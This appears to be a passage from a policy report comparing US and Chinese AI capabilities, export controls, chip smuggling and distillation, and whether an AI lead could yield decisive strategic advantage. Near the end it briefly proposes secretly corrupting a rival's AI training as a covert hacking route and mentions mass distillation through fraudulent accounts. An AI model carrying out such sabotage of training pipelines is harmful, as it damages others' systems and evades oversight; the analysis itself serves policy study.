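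Data centre counts and power capacity are even worse measures of compute. The AI Index counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compares power capacity instead and forecasts 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and more than 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. Counting chips gives a ratio of about seven to one. Many data centres only store files or run websites, and published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

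A national total also doesn't show how much compute any one laboratory can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 60% of ChinaTalk's figure for all of China. The five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and the rest served other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements people see.

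### Where does the order change?

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with the G7 countries and their partners in eight areas that AI depends on. It rates China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy. It rates the G7 side dominant in chips, cloud computing and applications, slightly ahead in communications networks, and level with China in models. The comparison makes the United States look stronger than it is alone, because it also counts what American allies make.

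China has a large advantage in electricity. The AI Index found that its reserve margin, the generating capacity a grid has beyond peak demand, had never fallen below 80%, about twice what it needs. American data centres often have to wait for a grid that has had too little investment for decades. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's power building could help it bridge the "electron gap". Cheap power helps China run its chips but cannot make up for a shortage of them, and part of the surplus only offsets their lower efficiency. Horinger draws 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's data centres needed about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025.

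The United States leads China on every measure of AI investment, but the size of the lead varies widely. The AI Index put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. It cautioned that this probably understates Chinese spending, much of which comes through government funds. Spending by the big cloud companies, which includes what they fund from their own profits, gives a ratio of about nine to one, or less than four to one using the higher estimate for China. Sales are a useful check on both measures, and they also favour the United States. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

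There is no good measure of talent. According to the AI Index, the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with much of the drop in the past year. This is a serious warning, since immigrants have founded and staffed many American AI companies. But the figure counts only arrivals, and the country could keep its lead for years with the people it already has. Chinese researchers produce 23.2% of the world's AI publications, and Chinese applicants file 69.7% of AI patents. These totals are weak evidence of quality, because a patent on a minor change to a factory camera counts as much as one on a new way to train models. American organisations still released more notable models in 2025, 50 to China's 30, though China's number had doubled in a year.

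China installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest year on record, and the United States installed 34,200. The count is reliable, but most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little or no AI, so it is better evidence of how much China manufactures than of a lead in AI.

Adoption figures are the least comparable. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), a summary of a CNN report, gives more than 700 million AI users in China, about half the population. The AI Index ranked the United States 24th, with 28.3% adoption, behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%. Yet the survey of American workers mentioned earlier found 41% using generative AI at work, not counting personal use. These figures depend on whether a "user" has tried a chatbot once or relies on one daily, and on whether an AI feature inside another app counts. They can't show whether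 China is ahead in everyday use, though it may well be.

### What can't outsiders see?

Test scores cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company finishes a model in January but releases it in April, and a Chinese company matches it in June and releases it at once, the releases are two months apart even though the American company was five months ahead. American companies have recently held back some of their strongest models for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so public comparisons probably understate their lead. Chinese companies may also have private models, but companies that want developers to adopt their open weights have good reason to release early.

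A large secret government project would be hard to hide completely, because it would need tens of thousands of chips, as much power as a town, and cooling. Satellites can find a data center that size, but they can't show who is using the computers inside. A government could take over part of a commercial site, or use a few hundred chips, which nobody would notice, to adapt an existing model for hacking. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

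Rented computing is the biggest unknown in ChinaTalk's table. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but counting compute by location attributes that capacity to Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. Smuggling, by contrast, leaves traces in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, and estimates that smuggling could account for about a third of the compute inside China.

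### What do other countries hold?

No other country is close to the United States and China in frontier models. The two account for nearly all the compute used to train such models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. But several other countries control things that both need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the AI chips that American companies design, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that goes into them. Asian countries supply most of the world's exports of AI-related goods, which were worth $3.8 trillion in 2025, according to Cueto's *US AI imports surge, report finds* (2026).

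If these suppliers withheld their products, they could slow either leader, though not equally. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supplies as America's. A supplier would also hurt itself, since it would lose its best customers and might need American protection. Countries without such a product can offer land, power and money. Malaysia hosts data centres that Chinese companies use, and the Gulf states invest in American AI firms. This gives them some influence over where compute goes, but a host can lose that influence if its chip supplier cuts it off.

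### Which leads are well established?

A lead is well established if it would survive the largest error its measurers think likely. The American lead in compute passes this test. If China could use 4.8 million H100-equivalents, the top of ChinaTalk's range, the United States would still have about three times as many. Even at the top of its estimated range, Horinger would have only an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2. China's leads in spare electricity and industrial robots are also too large for any plausible error to reverse.

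American models are ahead, but the size of their lead is uncertain. They consistently do better on independent tests with hard or private questions, and unreleased models probably widen the gap. Estimates from three to eight months are defensible, depending on the tests and the date, so a policy that works only if the lead is at least six months would be risky. Claims about which country leads in talent or everyday use have even weaker support, because nobody has counted the same thing in both countries.

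The most puzzling result is that China trails the United States by more than two years in its largest data centres but by only months in its models. Chinese developers may get more out of each chip, rent more compute abroad than anyone has counted, or learn quickly from what American companies publish and sell. Whether more American chips would lengthen the lead depends on which of these explanations is right.

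## Can a country keep its lead?

A country whose rival has several times its computing power can narrow the gap in AI by learning from what the rival publishes and sells, and by getting hold of some of the rival's chips. This is probably why China is much closer to the United States in the quality of its models than in its data centres. If the country behind had to work everything out alone, the leader would keep a long lead.

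### How followers learn from leaders

The easiest way to catch up is to read published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could use. American companies have since become more secretive, but this has only partly protected their lead. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model gets much better at mathematics if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, but kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later. Knowing that an idea works spares followers many failed experiments, though nobody has a good measure of how much time this saves.

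Open-weight releases at first mostly helped China. For example, Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model. Now that the best open-weight models are Chinese, these releases do more to help other countries catch up with the United States and China.

A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected Google Gemini's worked solutions to 1,000 hard questions and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised Qwen's score on a difficult school mathematics contest from 27% to 50%. Qwen had already learned most of the mathematics, and the examples mainly trained it to reason at length.

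In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 1,000 words each, that would be 16 billion words, well under 1% of the text DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Distillation therefore cannot replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of words, but it can replace much of the slow and expensive later work of writing and grading good examples.

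A country that stole a model's weights would immediately erase its rival's lead in that model. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte of data, which a ten-gigabit connection could copy in under 15 minutes. There is no public evidence that any country has stolen a frontier model, though a victim might not know or might not disclose it. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies. The thief would still need chips to run a stolen model, and would fall behind again when the next model came out.

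### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a country that is allowed to have them, then ship them to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

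The mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese trade records could account for only part of this. Juniewicz analysed the mismatch for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At a rough price of $30,000 each, $3 billion would buy about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Smuggling matters a lot to China but adds little to the world's total AI computing capacity. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would grow by another 450,000 in about a week.

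Chinese companies get even more compute by renting it abroad, more than twice as much by ChinaTalk's estimates. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers found signs that developers of Chinese models had used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. These signs don't prove smuggling, because the developers could have rented the chips in another country.

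### How long a lead does more compute buy?

Even a follower that copies nothing benefits from falling costs. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the leader has $R$ times as much compute as the follower, and the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of $c$ each year, the follower can afford the leader's current model after

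$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln c} \text{ years}$$

Falling costs alone don't close the gap, because the leader's compute also goes further each year. As costs fall, a country with less compute can reach the leader's current capabilities, but some months later.

Epoch AI's figure is for the cost of using models, and the cost of training them may fall more slowly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to train a model of a given quality halved about every eight months, which makes $c$ about 2.8. The table gives the lead at both rates, using compute ratios from ChinaTalk's estimates and the American share of the world's AI chips.

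| American compute compared with what Chinese companies can use | Lead if costs fall 13-fold a year | Lead if costs halve every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 (end of 2025) | 8 months | 19 months |
| 8 to 1 (China loses its rented chips) | 10 months | 24 months |
| 11 to 1 (China also loses its smuggled chips) | 11 months | 28 months |

This model is crude because it leaves out talent, data and copying. Most estimates of the actual gap between American and Chinese AI models are below the lowest figure in the table, which suggests that copying helps China a good deal. The table also shows that leads are hard to extend, since ending all foreign rentals would add only about two to five months.

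### How export controls developed

Anyone who wants to send a controlled chip to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they bind Taiwan's TSMC as well as Nvidia. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

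$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

The first export rules, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H800, which fell outside the limits because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 the bureau changed the limits to cover such chips. It also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*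 explains. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400.

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. In August Nvidia promised the government 15% of the revenue, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP, if the government received 25% of the revenue.

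The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the rules for exporting certain advanced chips to China from 15 January. Officials now consider each licence application individually instead of presuming they will refuse it. An exporter has to certify that American customers have enough of the chip and that making more for China won't use factory capacity those customers need. An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test the chips.

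Nvidia expected little from the change. By May 2026 its sales forecast left out Chinese data centres, according to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

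US export controls applied to shipping a chip but not to renting time on one, so a Chinese company that needed a licence to own restricted chips in Malaysia could rent them there without one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export.

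The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant compute as a combined TPP of 12 million, about 760 H100s, in one data centre or a linked group.

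Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This could become a loophole, since a company like ByteDance can use the same chips to recommend videos and to train a chatbot.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, no matter who will use them, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

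Two press accounts of the rule differ from its official text. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) said on 16 November that the rule "took effect immediately", but according to the official text it took effect on publication in the Federal Register, on 19 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) said that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licences. The official text gives the 90 days to data centres already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies. These data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue, or they will face export restrictions.

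The rule followed a political scandal over Megaspeed, which American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. ABC News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

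### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

If China could make enough good chips of its own, American controls would stop mattering. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, is far from doing that. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker on average, so its output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the high end of the estimate, the figure is only 6%.

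The biggest constraint now is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data. Without it, a fast processor sits idle much of the time. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile will probably run out this year. The remaining 750,000 use slower memory, which limits the work they do well.

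Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. By 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's factories can supply to Huawei, and will get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei does. Together, these differences mean Huawei would produce around 1% of Nvidia's compute if it used only Chinese memory. If it also smuggled in ten times that amount of memory, it would reach only about 11%.

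Huawei's processors are hard to improve because export controls keep China from buying the most advanced chip-printing machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei plans to introduce AI chips with stacked layers of circuits that year, which would fit more computing into the same area, but Nvidia should have a similar design two years earlier. Forecasts this far ahead could easily be wrong about China's factories, but Huawei would have to do many times better than this one predicts to match Nvidia.

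### Are the controls working?

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways the competition could go. In one, the United States enforces its controls, stops distillation and speeds up the use of AI, and democracies gain a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese companies catch up with the help of American chips. Anthropic argues that talent, data and clever methods matter little without enough compute, and that China already has plenty of talent. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made a similar case in 2025, arguing in part that Huawei could not come close to matching Nvidia's output. Governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas because only a few companies make the best chips and the machines that produce them.

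The lead Anthropic hopes for is plausible on the arithmetic above. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute, which works out to a lead of 11 to 28 months. But that assumes nearly perfect enforcement and an end to copying. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the policies it recommends. Its two scenarios leave out a third possibility, that controls tighten and Chinese models stay close anyway. That has been roughly the pattern since 2022, although Anthropic can fairly reply that the controls have had many gaps.

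Critics say, with some evidence, that the controls push China to become self-sufficient. Chinese chipmakers had 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%, according to Mills. Controls on chips created demand for Chinese alternatives, and Beijing added to it by discouraging purchases from Nvidia. But China had been spending heavily on its chip industry for years before October 2022, and controls on manufacturing equipment and memory have limited how much the industry can produce. So far, Chinese companies have gained a larger share of a market that is short of chips. The critics could still prove right in the 2030s if Chinese firms learn to make the equipment they can't buy.

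Another objection is that American companies lose sales that pay for American research. SIA (2024), the American chip industry's association, points out that overseas customers account for more than 80% of the industry's sales. So far, Nvidia has not suffered much. Its revenue grew from $27 billion in its 2023 financial year to $216 billion in 2026. China accounted for only 9% of the 2026 total, but that was still about $19 billion, roughly three times what Nvidia earned there in 2023. While customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, losing a Chinese buyer costs Nvidia little. The objection would be stronger in a slump, and it is already stronger for chip equipment makers, which depend more on Chinese customers.

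The critics' strongest argument is that controls raise tension. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for motors and electronics. The United States then suspended its rule for a year from 10 November, and China agreed to license exports of several minerals again, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Since then, each new American restriction has risked another cut in mineral supplies, which makes controls harder to enforce consistently.

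The controls have probably slowed China down. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said that access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact. Chinese executives have reason to exaggerate if they want more chips, but ChinaTalk's figures also suggest a real shortage. The size of the effect is a guess, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect America's lead. The rule will probably preserve a few months of that lead if officials enforce it.

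### From controlling chips to controlling models

In 2026 the American government also began to restrict who could use the models themselves. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

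Closed models are easier to control than chips, because a company that runs a model in its own data centres can switch it off for everyone in an hour, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working for years. Holding back a model to protect a country's lead also stops rivals from distilling it, but it cuts off the paying customers whose money buys the next generation of chips and delays any benefit to the American economy.

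The rules for making that choice are not public. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. The November chip rule also removed the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. That rule was a worldwide licensing plan that neither administration enforced. Companies therefore have less written guidance than before on which models they may release, even though the government has shown it can make them withdraw one.

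## Could the first country to reach advanced AI dominate the rest?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a single AI project could dictate the future if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. According to *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) guide to the chapter on this argument, the project could then form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.

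World domination is hard to test for, so Pimpale proposes a narrower standard in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. The leader must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, must keep advancing while it does so, and must plausibly be willing to stop them. A plague that spared only a chosen few might meet the standard for a terrorist group, but not for a democracy that would never release it. A country can be by far the most powerful in the world and still fall far short of this standard, as the United States did in the 1990s.

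### The argument for dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known recent case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Together with Bostrom's reasoning, it comes to five premises:

1. The first country to reach AGI can use it to speed up AI research, and so reaches superintelligence well before its rivals.
2. Superintelligence compresses decades of military research into a few years.
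3. The leader can turn that research into working weapons, in large enough numbers, before its rivals catch up.
4. Those weapons would defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons.
5. The leader still controls its AI and is willing to use the advantage.

If all five are true, the first country to reach AGI could dominate the rest.

Bostrom did the most to support the first premise. Leading technology projects have often been only a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rivals. How much such a lead matters depends on how fast the leader's AI improves. If it goes from human level to superintelligence in three months, a follower six months behind will not yet have reached human level when the leader finishes. If the same improvement takes five years, the follower will stay close behind throughout. Pimpale thinks the slower case fits today's AI better, because language models take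 a long time to train.

Aschenbrenner's case for the next three premises starts with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and 292 lives, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and at least 20,000 lives. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that if AI improves fast enough, a lead of "mere months" might be enough.

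The third premise is the most disputed. A country may be months ahead in AI but unable to build anything with that lead before its rivals catch up.

### How much is a lead of months worth?

If AI makes military research $s$ times faster in two countries, and one is $L$ months ahead, its weapon designs will be about $s \times L$ months ahead, measured at today's rate of progress.

| Lead in AI | Lead in designs if research is 10 times faster | Lead in designs if research is 30 times faster |
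|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 8 months | 6.7 years | 20 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 60 years |

The American lead over China in late 2026 is probably between three and eight months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up technological progress about tenfold. At that rate, even an eight-month lead would equal less than seven years of ordinary progress. To match the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War, the United States would need a two-year lead or a thirtyfold speed-up.

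The Gulf War also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no way to strike the United States, and the coalition bombed it for more than five weeks before the ground war. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, let the coalition's technology do far more damage than it would have done against a skilled army. The United States and its allies had a similar technological lead over the Taliban but did not defeat them in 20 years. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* accepts that AI "wonder weapons" could transform war, but expects powerful states to still face limits in turning military strength into the political results they want.

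To turn a design into a weapon, a country also has to build factories, fix the faults that show up in production, and train people or robots to use the weapon. This delay does not by itself shorten the lead. If every new weapon takes three years to reach the field, a country eight months ahead in AI will still have the weapon eight months before its rival, and it has those eight months to achieve something lasting. But the rival will have had three years to watch the factories go up, and it only needs a countermeasure, which may be much simpler than the weapon.

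Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories. This could greatly shorten the delay, but the leader would first have to build the robots in ordinary factories during the same few months. The third premise is therefore most believable for weapons that need little or no manufacturing.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to KatjaGrace's guide, doubted that a small group could ever get far enough ahead to outcompete the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to do so. This objection is weaker against a large country. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so it would match everyone else combined if it became three times as productive. But tripling the output of a whole economy takes much longer than speeding up one laboratory.

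### Could AI cancel a nuclear deterrent?

A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that this changed conflict between great powers. Before 1945 an intense conflict was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by risking nuclear war. To regain the advantage that strength once gave, the leader in AI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, shoot them down afterwards, or stop anyone from ordering the launch.

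Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The US Navy plans 12 new Columbia-class submarines, which should serve into the 2080s. Before the last of them made its first patrol, submarine detection would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when they retire. One possible route is a better superconductor, a material that can help detect the slight magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for such materials, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

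Better science would not immediately expose every submarine in the ocean. A submarine's magnetic disturbance fades with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times as sensitive to detect it from ten times as far. If AI extended a sensor's range from one kilometre to ten, each sensor would cover about 314 square kilometres, and it would take around half a million to watch the whole Pacific at once. An economy with many robot factories could make that many, but its rival would see them arriving. The rival could also move its submarines somewhere safer. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

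The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at the same moment. If it has to hit $n$ submarines, trucks and bombers, and hits each with probability $p$, then, treating the attempts as independent, its chance of leaving none is

$$P = p^{n}$$

With 100 targets and a 99% chance of hitting each, the attacker hits all of them only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, the attacker hits them all 90% of the time, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. Real failures would not be independent, which makes things worse for a cautious attacker, because one decoy that fools the AI could fool it everywhere. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the odds of an untried operation with thousands of uncertain steps.

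Missile defence has to be similarly close to perfect. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which defenders reportedly stopped 99%. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5%. He expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Fearon replies that the other side can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver warheads without missiles. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to get around American missile defences. A desperate government could also smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's cities in advance.

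An attacker could target command systems to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the forces. Countermeasures against this are particularly cheap. Fearon recommends keeping the computers that control nuclear weapons off every outside network (a strict "air gap") and encrypting radio messages with printed tables of random codes. A government can also arrange for retaliation without new orders. Each British prime minister writes letters telling submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The effects of even a successful attack on communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before its victim recovered.

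Rendall and colleagues object that people can't easily judge the limits of superintelligence, and that a threat isn't improbable just because we can't picture it. That is fair, but it is a reason to be uncertain about dominance rather than confident in it. Fearon has the stronger case on a deliberate first strike, because the attacker needs to be nearly certain of success while the defender only needs to leave some doubt.

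Fearon's case is weaker on timing. Air gaps and decoys can be put in place quickly, but new submarines and missiles can take a decade, and a rival may not start in time if it doesn't know how good the leader's sensors have become. Fearon expects that AI could weaken today's nuclear forces for a while and set off an arms race to restore them. Small nuclear powers are the most vulnerable. Britain usually has just one armed submarine on patrol, so an enemy that could find one submarine would come close to disarming the country. Against China or Russia, the same enemy would still face hundreds of missiles.

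### Could a cyberattack be enough?

Hacking suits a short lead better than any other form of attack because it needs no factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that even before superintelligence is widely deployed, the first such systems might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking. Fearon partly agrees. He says a country that could disable a rival's military communications while finding and closing every security hole in its own would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least in the short run, but he does not know whether that is realistic.

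It would be hard to turn this into lasting power. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which don't. Nuclear weapons are public, so a government can threaten to use them for decades without firing one. A secret way into a rival's power grid is covert, because if the leader proves it has one, the rival will look for the flaw and fix it. The leader can therefore use it for one surprise attack but not for years of threats. After the attack, engineers would start restoring the systems. Only an invasion or a bombing campaign could stop them, and the rival's nuclear weapons would still deter either one.

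Secretly corrupting a rival's AI training seems a more promising use of hacking. If the leader could keep this up for years, it could stretch a lead of months into a much longer one, and this comes closest to Pimpale's definition. But it would work only while the rival failed to notice, and the rival could try the same thing.

Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a lead of about half a year in a militarily useful skill, but no government is known to have tried to use that lead to pressure other countries. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what an aggressive state could do with such a lead.

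### Could one economy outgrow all the others?

A large and lasting difference in growth would eventually give one country more of everything, including weapons. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma examined when a short lead in AI could produce such a difference. Sytsma modelled two rival blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own.

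Each gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests, but the gaps also feed one another. Wider use brings experience that improves the AI, and better AI finds wider use. If hardware is plentiful and AI does not directly speed up its own improvement, the lead grows when

$$\beta\rho > r_x r_z$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly wider use improves the AI, $\rho$ is how strongly better AI widens its use, and $r_x$ and $r_z$ are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If both rates are 20%, the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows if $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both above 0.2. Nobody has measured $\beta$ or $\rho$ for AGI.

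Sytsma therefore ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A three-month head start was enough in 46% of runs if investment adjusted quickly, and a two-year head start raised that to 62%.

These percentages depend on the inputs Sytsma chose, so they are not odds. The chosen range produces an intelligence explosion in five of every eight draws, and 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap had one. By rough arithmetic, nearly 80% of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached that gap, compared with about 5% of the runs without one. In the runs where the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average. So whether a small head start becomes economic dominance depends mostly on whether AI can keep improving itself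 faster than rivals can copy it. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can control it.

Even an economy a hundred times larger than a rival's would not let a country force that rival to obey. The American economy is already around a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon uses this case to argue that economic size no longer decides whether a nuclear state can defend itself. But a China with 1% of American output could keep invaders out and still lose most of its influence over its neighbours, its trade and the rules of world finance. This would be a huge shift in power, though not domination in Bostrom's sense, and it would take years to build up.

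### From AGI to national power

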